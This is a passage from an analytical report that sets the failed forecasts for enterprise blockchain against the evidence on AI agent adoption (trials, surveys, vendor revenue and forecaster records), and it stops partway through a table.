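The strongest evidence that blockchains have a paying use comes from stablecoins, digital coins that the issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Whale Alert's *Stablecoin payments rise 45% to $482 billion* (2026), which cites the data firm Allium, reports that stablecoin payments reached $482 billion through September 2026, up 45% on a year earlier, and that the coins in circulation were worth about $305 billion. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have connected stablecoins to their own payment systems.

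PYMNTS's *Circle's $13.9 Trillion Stablecoin Paradox* (2026) covers only one issuer, but the figure in its title is almost thirty times Allium's total for payments in all stablecoins. Much of the difference probably comes from traders moving coins between exchanges and from programs that send them back and forth, so Allium's total is the better measure of adoption.

Banks and fund managers have put other assets on ledgers too. BlackRock's tokenised fund, whose shares exist as entries on a public blockchain, passed $1 billion in March 2025, a year after its launch. JPMorgan's network for exchanging payment information had more than 200 member banks in 2019, and HFS Research later counted more than 400 institutions. The largest volumes are in repos, which are short loans secured by bonds. Broadridge, an American company, runs a ledger that handled an average of more than $300 billion of repos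 a day in late 2025. Many repos last one night, so the same money can be counted again the next day, but large banks use the ledger routinely. Broadridge built it with software from Digital Asset, the company whose ledger ASX abandoned.

Wüst and Gervais had expected blockchains to suit finance better than supply chains, because a bond or a bank balance exists only as a record, and no one has to check it against physical goods. They also warned that a private issuer of digital dollars is itself a trusted party, since it has to hold the real dollars. By their test, Circle or Broadridge could use an ordinary database instead. The advantage of a stablecoin is that anyone can hold it and pass it on without opening an account with the issuer, which members-only ledgers were not designed to allow.

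Whether these volumes rescue the old forecasts depends on which forecast is at issue:

- The World Economic Forum's respondents expected 10% of world GDP on blockchains by 2025. The stablecoins in circulation come to about a quarter of one percent.
- Santander and its partners thought ledgers could cut banks' costs by $15–20 billion a year by 2022. If stablecoins saved their users 3% on $482 billion of payments, which is probably generous, that would be about $14 billion. But it would come four years late, and some of it would be fees that banks had lost.
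- Gartner expected nearly a quarter of blockchain's business value to come from digital cash. This is the closest match in kind, though the total value of payments says little about the value that blockchains add to them.

The forecasts that gave a date still count as misses. The broader claim that blockchains would one day carry large sums for ordinary businesses is coming true, but late and mostly outside the consortia that were supposed to make it happen. Middlemen have also survived. PYMNTS's *Stablecoins Are Becoming Commodities. The Infrastructure Around Them Isn't* (2026) reports that stablecoins are creating new business for intermediaries, and Circle's earnings have grown more slowly than the money moving through its coin. A forecaster who concluded in 2023 that blockchain had no paying use would have been right about shipping documents but wrong about payments.

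### Coding agents against a programmer working alone

Coding is the strongest candidate for a killer use case for AI agents. The alternatives are clear, since a company can have programmers write the software without an agent or buy a finished product. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had already passed up a software purchase because of coding agents. This is still a survey answer, but it describes a choice between an agent and the next best option, which the blockchain surveys didn't ask about.

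Results from controlled trials are more mixed. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that gave randomly chosen programmers an AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 programmers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though chance alone would typically move that estimate by about ten percentage points either way. Less experienced programmers gained more.

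The research group METR found the opposite among experts. In a 2025 trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited sixteen experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

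That result matters beyond programming because most figures on AI's benefits come from asking people. These developers misjudged the effect on their own work by about forty percentage points, and a manager who reports that agents have made a department faster has usually seen much less of the work than the developers had seen of theirs.

Both findings concern tools much weaker than the agents companies use today. In a second trial that METR began in August 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where it helps most. Their reluctance to work without AI is evidence that it is useful. When TradeLens closed, by contrast, shippers could go back to the carriers' own tracking pages.

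Coding therefore probably meets the strict definition for many companies. Switching is easy, because a programmer can try an agent on one task and drop it the same day, so even a modest gain is enough to justify it. Code is also easy to check, since a program can run thousands of tests on it in minutes. Few other office tasks can be checked this way, which is a reason not to assume that companies will adopt other agents at the same rate as coding agents.

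### Customer service, and the missing profits

The best evidence on customer service comes from a company that introduced an AI assistant to its support staff in stages. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), compared 5,172 workers before and after they gained access. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided what to send. They resolved 15% more issues an hour on average with the assistant. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

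That gain came from helping staff, and it doesn't show that an AI agent can take the calls alone. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its 45 job cuts, which is a warning against treating helping staff and replacing them as the same.

The effect has been hard to find across whole workforces. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay and employment records. The workers came from eleven occupations that seemed especially open to AI, including customer support and software development. By the end of 2024, chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the eleven occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of more than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a forty-hour week.

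Such a saving raises a company's profits only if the company then employs fewer people or sells more of what they make. This may be why just 37% of McKinsey's respondents report any effect of AI on operating profit. That share stayed flat over a year in which many more large organisations began scaling agents. Yotzov and colleagues found effects even less often, with more than 80% of firms reporting no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years.

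These numbers resemble the Cambridge finding that 62% of those who had abandoned a blockchain project saw no tangible benefit. But most companies in the AI surveys are still paying for AI, and many are expanding their use of it. A use can also pay for itself without noticeably changing a company's profit. A chief executive may truthfully answer "no effect" to the profit question when agents save $2 million in a company with $5 billion in costs, even if the agents cost only $500,000.

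Advocates of AI say profits are missing because companies need time to reorganise, the same argument Wladawsky-Berger made for blockchain. The argument deserves more weight for AI because trials have measured gains on particular tasks against a realistic alternative, while no comparable trial tested a shared ledger against a database. It would deserve less weight if the 37% figure were still flat in two or three years and most large companies were routinely using agents by then.

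### Agent washing

Some of the disappointment may come from products that aren't agents. In June 2025 Gartner described "agent washing", in which suppliers rename existing products such as chatbots and AI assistants without adding the ability to pursue a goal and take action. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were genuine. Two months later, Gartner (2025) distinguished agents from other products by their ability to carry out complex tasks from start to finish. Its example was a security agent that monitors network traffic, assesses a threat and begins the response itself.

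Some suppliers sell AI agents in name only, much as some projects were blockchain in name only. A mid-2025 estimate counted about 130 genuine suppliers among "thousands", which is about 6.5% if "thousands" means 2,000 and under 3% if it means 5,000. The Cambridge study put 3% of live blockchain networks in its strictest category. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since one figure counts sellers and the other counts working systems. If the 130 include the largest suppliers, most of the agents in use could be genuine even though most sellers are not. Building a working agent has also become much easier since the estimate was made.

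Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma added that many uses sold as agentic "don't require agentic implementations", according to Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. Wüst and Gervais gave the same advice about blockchains, and companies can apply it to agents. Accounting software is enough for uniform invoices, and a chatbot for wording emails. An agent can be worth using for irregular work if someone can check the result for less than the work would have cost without it.

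Mislabeling matters more with agents, though. A retailer that bought a "blockchain" and received a database could still trace its mangoes, but a company that buys an "agent" and receives a chatbot still needs a clerk to process each invoice, so it saves little of the labor it hoped to save. It may also tell McKinsey that it is scaling agents. A buyer can easily check whether a product is an agent by giving it an invoice for forty cartons when the warehouse logged thirty-six, and seeing whether it looks up the delivery without being told to.

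## Which warning signs were visible, and which AI agents show

Forecasters have to rely on public signs to judge a whole technology, whereas a buyer can test a single agent in an afternoon. Many signs of trouble for enterprise blockchain appeared years before the closures, but they look clearer now than they did then. Anyone who knows that TradeLens closed can search its history for warning signs and will find some. So for each sign, it matters whether a forecaster could have read about it at the time, and whether it also appeared before technologies that succeeded.

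### Seven signs and their dates

The dates below are when each sign first became clear in public.

- November 2016, rivals staying out. Goldman Sachs and Santander left R3's group of more than 70 financial firms, as Hackett reported in *Why Goldman Sachs and Santander Are Bailing on R3’s Blockchain Group* (2016).
- 2018, good news coming mainly from sellers. In Xconomy's *Blockchain Gets Real?*, an IBM vice president called 2018 "the year of blockchain production". IBM also advertised its blockchain services on television during that autumn's World Series.
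- July 2018, near-term forecasts falling while distant ones rose. IDC cut its spending figure for 2018 and published a larger headline number for 2022.
- October 2018, projects stuck before production. In its payments journal, McKinsey's *Blockchain’s Occam problem* (2018) described many prototypes and no significant application at scale.
- September 2019, live networks with little traffic. Rauchs and colleagues published their finding that most networks had seen no extensive use since launch.
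- February 2021, vendors withdrawing. Journalists reported deep cuts at IBM's blockchain unit.
- 2022, dates that slipped repeatedly. ASX announced one delay in 2020 and several more in 2022.

Five of the seven warning signs were public by September 2019, almost three years before we.trade closed. ASX's delays became a clear pattern only in the year it abandoned the project. By then, the expected launch was further away than it had been in early 2020, whereas a late project that is making progress gets closer to launch.

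Outsiders could not see some of the best evidence, such as the "red" status that ASX's steering group had given its project or what shippers were paying TradeLens.

### Who doubted, and why

Kai Stinchcombe, who runs a financial services company for older people, made the bluntest early case against blockchain in *Ten years in, nobody has come up with a use for blockchain* (2017). He went through the proposed uses, from payments to voting, and argued that moving money and recording the transaction are already the cheap, automated part of most business. The expensive part, he argued, is checking who people are and settling disputes, and a ledger does neither. As evidence, he noted that the payments company Ripple had handled about $2 billion in the previous 30 days, roughly forty seconds' worth of traffic on SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages.

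His second essay, *Blockchain is crappy technology and a bad vision for the future* (The Next Web, 2018), has more useful evidence. Walmart started tracking bananas and mangoes from field to store in 2006 but gave up in 2009 because it couldn't get everyone to enter the data. In 2017 it tried again with a blockchain, which doesn't make data entry easier. A forecaster could have used this in 2018 to predict the trouble small farms later had joining.

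The research firm Forrester was less hostile and about as accurate. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Forrester Research*, its analyst Martha Bennett called 2018 "a year of reckoning" and compared following the field to living in two parallel universes, one of press and vendor hype and the other of people working on actual projects. That November, Roberts (2018) quoted Forrester's view in *Time to Ditch the Word ‘Blockchain’, Report Says* that the technology had not become a reliable source of revenue for its vendors and would not in 2019.

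Forrester's *Predictions 2019* also warned of a "blockchain winter", in which disappointed companies would stop investing altogether. Bennett expected technical problems to matter less than the difficulty of agreeing on data definitions, access and legal terms, and that difficulty is what delayed TradeLens. The following spring, Forrester's *It's Spring* acknowledged that the winter had not come but said the risk remained. Anyone who had put a high probability on a collapse in 2019 would have scored badly, even though the reasons behind the forecast were good.

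McKinsey's article reached a wider audience in January 2019, when Flood (2019), in *McKinsey comes out as highly pessimistic about Blockchain*, called it another in a "consistent stream of warnings". Its title refers to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest solution tends to be the best. McKinsey's *Blockchain’s Occam problem* gives several grounds for doubt:

- Simpler tools were improving too. SWIFT was already making cross-border payments faster and easier to track.
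- Few companies wanted to lead the development of a system that would benefit their competitors equally.
- By late 2017, many people working on blockchain in financial firms thought it immature or unnecessary, while their senior executives still made confident statements.
- Some companies ran pilots to look innovative and had little or no intention of building a commercial system.

The third point also helps explain Deloitte's surveys, which asked senior executives and therefore sampled the more confident group.

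The doubters' general scepticism was more useful to a forecaster than their views on which uses would survive. McKinsey suspected that supply chains and public records would eventually prove more valuable than finance, and listed a new registry of shipping containers among the promising advances. The best-known platform of that kind closed, and the largest volumes on ledgers today are in finance. Stinchcombe saw no use beyond speculation and illegal payments, but companies now pay one another in stablecoins.

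### Who was reassured

On 18 September 2019, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Second Global Enterprise Blockchain Benchmarking Study* reported that business value was slowly replacing hype. The claim had some basis. Two years earlier, only 8% of the network operators the centre surveyed had a live network, and its researchers now estimated that there were hundreds of live networks worldwide.

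The full report was more cautious than the announcement. It included the finding about light use, and showed that direct competitors were the participants in only 19% of the networks built for sharing between firms. It also showed that far more people were selling blockchain than running it, a sign that few people seem to have noticed. In mid-2018 the largest vendors each had more than 2,000 employees working on blockchain, up from 300 in 2016, while the largest network operator had about 70.

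One co-author, Keith Bear, had been an IBM vice president until January 2019, according to Ledger Insights' *Cambridge Uni*, and the sponsor, the investment firm Invesco, had blockchain projects of its own. These connections don't seem to have softened the findings, since the report classed 77% of live networks as blockchains in little more than name. Reading only the headline was a greater danger than bias in the report.

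Academic research was reassuring for a different reason, the long delay before publication. Jovanovic and colleagues studied how TradeLens could win industry-wide adoption, using 24 interviews and other material gathered between February 2018 and September 2021. The article appeared online in September 2022, when its newest evidence was a year old and two months before Maersk and IBM announced the closure. The researchers had noticed that adoption "remained sluggish" after launch and went back in 2019 to ask why. They still accurately called TradeLens a leading platform, and they expected such platforms to change fundamentally how companies collaborate.

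Datos Insights' *Putting TradeLens Under the Lens* reports that TradeLens's closure surprised many people in the industry, and points to conditions for success that its analyst had published in 2016 and 2019. One was that a trade platform should include financing, which TradeLens didn't offer. But we.trade was built around trade finance and closed first, so this condition would not have helped a forecaster much. The paper's other complaint, that TradeLens felt like an inner circle with a high barrier to entry, fits the carriers' behaviour better.

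### The sellers pull back

On 1 February 2021, CoinDesk's *IBM Blockchain Is a Shell of Its Former Self After Revenue Misses* quoted an unnamed source as saying there was "not really going to be a blockchain team any longer." CoinDesk's sources said the unit had missed its revenue targets by 90%, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM denies claim it greatly scaled back its blockchain unit* (2021). Axios' *IBM cuts back on blockchain* reported that IBM had cut up to 90% of the unit's staff. The revenue figure may have been misreported as a staffing figure. IBM said it had shifted some resources and remained committed to blockchain.

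A forecaster therefore had to weigh anonymous sources against a denial. Three months later, Microsoft removed much of the doubt about the market. It announced in *Action Required* (2021), dated 14 May, that it would retire Azure Blockchain Service, its cloud product for running members-only ledgers, on 10 September. It cited "lowered interest in our existing offering" and changes in the industry, and directed customers to a compatible product from the software firm ConsenSys. They had four months to move instead of the usual twelve, according to *Azure Blockchain's Quick Retirement* (Snodgrass, 2021).

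R3 shows how a correct reading of a company can still produce a wrong forecast. *Blockchain Firm R3 Is Running Out of Money, Sources Say* (Roberts, 2018) reported in June 2018 that one former employee put revenue at "10X short" of internal targets, and that two former employees expected the money to run out by early 2019. R3 replied that it had beaten its revenue target and had enough funding. It did survive, but with unusual help. According to Ledger Insights, R3 received hundreds of millions of dollars in 2019 from a legal settlement with Ripple, more than the roughly $100 million its backers had put in two years earlier.

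R3 cut 90 jobs in September 2023, about a fifth of its staff, according to PYMNTS's *Blockchain Company R3 Lays Off 20% of Staff*. By October 2024 it was looking for an investor or a buyer (Ledger Insights, *Enterprise blockchain firm R3 seeks investors or sale*, citing Bloomberg). R3's job cuts came after most of the well-known networks had closed, too late to be a warning sign. The cuts at IBM and Microsoft, by contrast, came more than a year before the first closures.

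### Signs that successful technologies also showed

A sign is useful only if it appears more often before one outcome than before the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of failures that the sign preceded by the share of successes that it preceded. Suppose a forecaster had records of ten technologies that failed and ten that succeeded. If experts had complained of hype before nine of the failures and eight of the successes, the ratio would be 9 ÷ 8, or about 1.1, and she would learn almost nothing from the complaints. If the main sellers had left before six of the failures and one of the successes, the ratio would be 6, and she would learn a lot from their departure.

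Nobody seems to have compiled such records for blockchain's seven signs. A few well-known successes still show which signs are weak.

Hype and doubt preceded both success and failure. Roberts noted in 2018 that online shopping and cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) had attracted unrealistic hype before they became ordinary. They attracted confident sceptics too. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll argued in *Newsweek* that online shopping lacked salespeople and a trustworthy way to send money. Like Stinchcombe, he compared the new technology with what people already had. But engineers could fix the payment problem, and did within a few years, whereas Stinchcombe was describing customers who didn't want the product.

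Forecasts for successful technologies also missed. In 1999 Forrester expected Americans to spend $184 billion in online shops in 2004. They spent about $70 billion, a miss of more than 60%, about twice the size of IDC's miss on blockchain spending in 2021. Good news from sellers is no better a warning sign, because sellers advertise any new product. Large software projects also run late so often that a delay alone is weak evidence of failure.

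Low use is a weak warning sign early on. Online shops took about 1% of US retail sales in 2000, but their sales kept growing by roughly 20% a year or more after the dot-com crash, whereas TradeLens's traffic barely rose after four large carriers had connected. Unfinished pilots are likewise a bad sign only once they are old.

Bennett gave the best reason to take it more seriously when rivals stay out. She told Roberts that one company, such as Amazon, could try something on the internet and create a big change, but that one company's decision to use blockchain didn't matter. Still, this sign isn't decisive for technologies that need cooperation. Barcodes were useful to a supermarket only if manufacturers printed them, and manufacturers had little reason to print them until supermarkets bought scanners. In 1976, two years after the first scan in an Ohio supermarket, *Business Week* was already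 calling the scanner a failure, but barcodes are now on nearly everything.

Sellers also left the cloud market. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Verizon both closed public cloud services in 2016. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by about 55% that year, so the departing companies had lost to a competitor. When IBM and Microsoft pulled back from blockchain, no rival was growing quickly at their expense. Departures are therefore a strong warning sign only when the remaining sellers aren't growing, and a forecaster needs revenue figures to check this.

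### AI agents on the same signs

The table adds weak revenue as an eighth sign. The second column is a judgment based on the comparisons above, because there are too few cases to calculate the ratios.

| Sign | Value as a warning | AI agents in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term forecasts fall while distant ones rise | Weak | Absent, for AI as a whole | US firms' use of AI is 2.3 points above what they predicted six months earlier |
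| Projects stuck in pilot | Moderate, if the projects are old | Absent in large companies | The share only experimenting with agents or piloting them fell from 43% to 33% in a year |
| Little traffic after launch | Strong, if it doesn't grow | Unclear | No public count shows how many tasks companies' agents complete |
| Dates that slip repeatedly | Weak | Present, for job cuts | 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected cuts within a year, 14% reported them, and 39% now expect them |
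| Rivals staying out | Strong, for shared systems | Absent | A company can run an invoice agent even if no competitor has one |
| Good news mainly from sellers | Weak | Present | The main figures on agents come from consultancies and software firms, and neither the Census Bureau nor Gallup counts agents |
| Vendors withdrawing | Strong, if no other vendor is growing | Absent | Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future spending |
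| Vendor revenue far below expectations | Strong | Absent | Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year |

The two signs that AI agents show are weak warnings. It is unclear whether they show a third, much stronger one, and companies could settle that by publishing how many invoices or customer requests their agents finish without help. Some ratings would change if the question were narrower. Among organisations with less than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents stayed at 22% for a year, which looks more like a stall. If the question were about a shared market where many companies' agents trade with one another, rivals could also stay out.

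The last two rows partly measure the same thing, because a company whose sales are growing quickly has little reason to leave. Counting them as two independent signs would exaggerate the case for agents.

### What the sellers earn

Blockchain's sellers published little about their revenue, which was a reason for caution. IBM did not report blockchain sales separately, but WinterGreen Research credited it with 32% of the market in 2017, according to Market Realist's *Can IBM's Blockchain Retain Its Market Share?* (2018). WinterGreen's *Blockchain* put the market at $708 million, so IBM's share would have been about $227 million. That was about 0.3% of IBM's total revenue, even though IBM led the market. WinterGreen forecast a market of $60.7 billion by 2024, which would have required the market to grow almost 90% a year for seven years.

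R3's parent company has never published annual results. Its British subsidiary had revenue of just over £13 million in 2019 and lost £19.6 million, according to The Block's *R3 says it's in a 'very strong cash position'*. These figures depend on how R3 divided income between its companies, and R3 warned that applying them to the whole group would be "misleading and foolish". By the end of 2021 the subsidiary's losses had reached £70 million, Ledger Insights reported.

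AI companies have much higher revenue. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in as much in a little over a day as IBM's blockchain business probably did in all of 2017. The quarterly figure is also more than two and a half times what IDC expected the whole world to spend on blockchain in 2021. Anthropic sells chatbots and access to its models as well as agents, so only part of this revenue is evidence about agents.

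The same filing also shows that quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. That implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is weak evidence about whether customers want the product.

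The larger risk is the $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. They equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if sales keep growing fast for years. The commitments show that the company expects lasting demand, but they don't prove that demand will last.

### Whether spending means lasting use

Payments for AI are better evidence of use than payments for blockchain, which went mostly to consultants and system builders. AI companies charge many business customers by the token, so the charges stop if an agent stops running. Fixed subscriptions are weaker evidence, because a company may keep paying for employees who never log in.

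However, at least 92% of Anthropic's revenue comes from spending that is less than a year old. Even if every customer from the third quarter of 2025 were still spending as much as they did then, they would account for only $1.4 billion of the $17 billion. Much of the newer spending has probably not yet been through a yearly budget review. A company can fund an experiment for a year out of curiosity, or from fear of falling behind, as the banks did when they joined R3.

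Fast revenue growth can also hide the loss of customers. Suppose 100 companies each spend $10,000 on agents in the first year. In the second year 60 of them stop, and 500 new ones start at the same price. The seller's revenue rises from $1 million to $5.4 million, even though most of its original customers have left. Forecasters can detect this by asking for retention, which is what last year's customers spend this year as a share of what they spent last year. Here it is 40%, which would suggest that many of the 500 new customers will also leave.

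Some customers are start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money. If that funding ran out, AI sales would fall even if the products were useful. Something similar happened to Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that ran the early internet. Its quarterly revenue fell by more than a third between January and July 2001, as dot-com companies and telephone carriers ran out of money, while the number of people using the internet kept growing.

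A forecaster should therefore consider the fate of the sellers separately from that of the technology. If Anthropic's revenue fell by a third next year, investors might lose heavily while companies kept using agents, perhaps from a cheaper supplier. A better test of adoption will come during 2027, when the companies that started paying for agents in 2026 decide whether to budget for them again.

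## What has been forecast for AI agents, and the results so far

Several forecasts about agents reach their target dates before companies make those budget decisions, the earliest at the end of December 2026. Most come from firms that advise buyers and sellers of software. Gartner alone has published more than six since June 2025.

### Applications that "include" agents

In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise software applications would contain task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the same press release, the figure is "up to 40%". A true share of 12% would be far below the first forecast but consistent with the second.

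Two months earlier, Gartner (2025) had predicted that 33% of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. An application with a task-specific agent presumably includes agentic AI, so the August forecast predicts a higher share a year or two sooner. Gartner may have changed its mind or counted a different set of applications, but neither release explains the difference.

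Neither release gives a method or a list of applications, so nobody outside Gartner can repeat the count. Suppose 100 applications are on sale. Fifty have an assistant that drafts text when a clerk asks, 20 have an agent that prepares a payment and waits for approval, 10 have an agent that pays without asking, and 20 have no AI. The share with agents is 10%, 30% or 80%, depending on what counts as an agent. Gartner separates assistants from agents, which should rule out the 80%, but agent washing makes the two hard to distinguish using product descriptions. An application also "includes" an agent even if no customer has switched it on.

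Gartner's forecast is due within weeks, and it can't be scored. McKinsey's figure for large organisations scaling agents is also 40%, but it is a share of buyers, while Gartner's is a share of products.

In June 2025 Gartner also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own by 2028, up from zero in 2024. Nobody counts work decisions, and the share depends on what counts as one. In an office of 100 clerks who each make 50 decisions a day, an agent that sorts 1,000 emails a day into "urgent" and "later" would make a sixth of all decisions (1,000 of 6,000), which is more than 15%. If only decisions about money counted, the same agent would make none.

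### What counts as cancelling a project

Gartner's June release had a gloomier headline forecast, that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The only survey data in the release come from a January 2025 poll that asked 3,412 webinar attendees about their organisations' investment in agents, which doesn't help estimate how many projects will be cancelled. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly, 42% had invested cautiously, 8% had invested nothing, and the other 31% were waiting or unsure.

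Gartner doesn't define "project" or "canceled". When Salesforce cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few, it may have canceled hundreds of projects or simplified one. A company that moves its invoices from one supplier's agent to another's has canceled a contract but still uses an agent. Whether proofs of concept count as projects matters even more, because companies in the 2025 S&P survey had already scrapped an average of 46% of theirs. If they all count, Gartner was predicting roughly what companies already did.

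Whether the forecast proves right also depends on which projects are counted. Suppose 100 agent projects were running when Gartner made its forecast, and companies cancel 45 of them by the end of 2027. The cancellation rate for that group is 45%, and the forecast is right. If companies start another 900 projects in the meantime and cancel 180, the rate across all projects is 22.5% (225 of 1,000), and the forecast is wrong.

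### A version that could be settled

A forecaster could repair the question by fixing the group of projects in advance and naming someone to count:

> What share of the AI agent projects that 500 named companies had in a pilot or in production on 1 January 2027 will have no agent doing the work in December 2027?

It also needs rules for awkward cases.

- The companies list their projects in January, before anyone knows which will stop.
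- An agent is doing the work if the company's logs show that it completed at least one live task in December. A company can therefore change suppliers, or move a pilot into production, without cancelling anything.
- A named research firm publishes the count by the end of March 2028. If fewer than 400 companies have answered, nobody scores the question.

A forecaster can then state a probability, such as 60%, that the share will exceed 40%. If the share turns out to be 25%, her Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36.

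This count would cost money and require the cooperation of 500 companies. A cheaper question would use McKinsey's existing survey: what share of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue will say in 2027 that they are scaling agents? The last two results, 27% and 40%, give forecasters a baseline. But McKinsey's term "scaling" is vague, and the firm has changed its definitions before, so the question should be cancelled if the wording changes.

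### Deloitte's $35 billion

In November 2025 Deloitte wrote that the market for autonomous AI agents could reach $8.5 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2030, which implies growth of about 42% a year. Deloitte's analysts combined projections from seven reports by other firms, according to an endnote that doesn't name them.

Combining seven estimates reduces error only if the seven firms made different mistakes. Some of the reports on sale also look unreliable. The publisher of *Global Agentic AI Market*, which may or may not be among the seven, offers shipment figures in thousands of square metres and recommends the report to "keyword manufacturers". It seems to have reused a template for a product like flooring.

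Deloitte then added 15% to 30% for a future in which companies coordinate their agents better and cancel fewer projects, which raises the 2030 figure to as much as $45 billion. Deloitte's source for the cancellations is Gartner's 40% forecast, so the upper figure depends on a forecast that nobody can prove right or wrong. Deloitte listed the $45 billion first among the key points in its press release, with the condition attached. Deloitte calls the $35 billion an "estimated value" on a page about its services for automated buying, and leaves out the "could".

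Deloitte's $8.5 billion forecast for 2026 already looks too low if it includes the AI models inside agent products. Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 adds up to about $33 billion. If agents account for roughly a quarter of that, Anthropic alone has sold about as much by September as Deloitte expected from the whole market all year. The forecast could still be about right if it counts only finished agent products. Deloitte doesn't say which definition it used.

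### Experts, the public and skilled forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, took more care over its questions. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), it asked 339 experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters" the same questions to forecast AI's progress and effects. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

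Some of the panelists have a commercial interest in AI. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's summary, reports that 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

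In one survey question, experts and members of the public forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist by 2030. The median expert expected 18%, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Across the survey, superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but tended to expect slightly less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

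The experts also forecast that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a question on a play-money prediction market that reuses the panel's wording. A survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes will settle the question, though an expert panel can choose a similar study if necessary. Bettors put the middle of their range for 2027 at just under 10%.

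*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes this source, the quarterly Real-Time Population Survey, which put the share at 6.3% in May 2026. Murphy and colleagues put the November 2024 figure at 4.1%, so the 2025 share was almost certainly above the 4% that experts expected. Part of the reason is that the experts had seen an earlier estimate of 2%, which was later revised. Revisions like this can cause problems even for a forecasting question that names its source.

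The share rose 2.2 points in those 18 months. If it keeps adding points at that pace, it will reach about 13% by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, about 33% a year, it will reach about 23%. The experts' 18% lies between the two, and the public's 10% is below both. The growth rate is uncertain because the 4.1% is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Poleg, who charts the series, describes it as early and worth watching. The series covers chatbots as well as agents.

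The experts' forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 23% of experts expected 90% or more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. The 60% forecast therefore scores 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't reflect how early the proof came. A forecaster who assumed the same chance each year, reaching 60% by 2040, would have given only about an 8% chance of this happening by November 2026.

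This panel's survey asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a slow, a moderate or a rapid scenario of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. It corrected the text after readers objected, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. A member who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if she thinks "rapid" has almost no chance of being the most common choice. The shares in the World Economic Forum's survey are easy to misread in the same way.

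### What has come due

In *가트너 2027 기술 트렌드 10개, 넷은 AI 에이전트 관리 기술*, a Korean article about Gartner's technology trends, Lee (2026) compares a forecast that coding agents will make 20% of public commits by the end of 2026 with an outside count. The count found signs of an agent in 19.4% of public pull requests in August. A commit is one saved change to a program's code, while a pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project. Because the units differ, Lee does not call the forecast a hit. The count also misses agents that leave no mark. Still, the forecast was probably close, and anyone with access to public code can check it.

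Forrester's *Predictions 2026* forecast that companies would delay a quarter of their planned AI spending into 2027, because only 15% of AI decision-makers had seen AI raise their organisation's earnings. Nobody recorded companies' total planned spending, so the exact figure can't be checked. However, 93% of respondents to one McKinsey survey had exceeded their AI budgets, which is evidence against the forecast.

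IDC (2025) made the vaguest forecast, that by 2027 half of enterprises would be using agents "to redefine how humans and machines collaborate". A company that uses a single agent to process invoices might meet that description.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Published method | Could outsiders check it? | Reading by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 40% of enterprise applications contain task-specific agents | End of 2026 | None | No | None |
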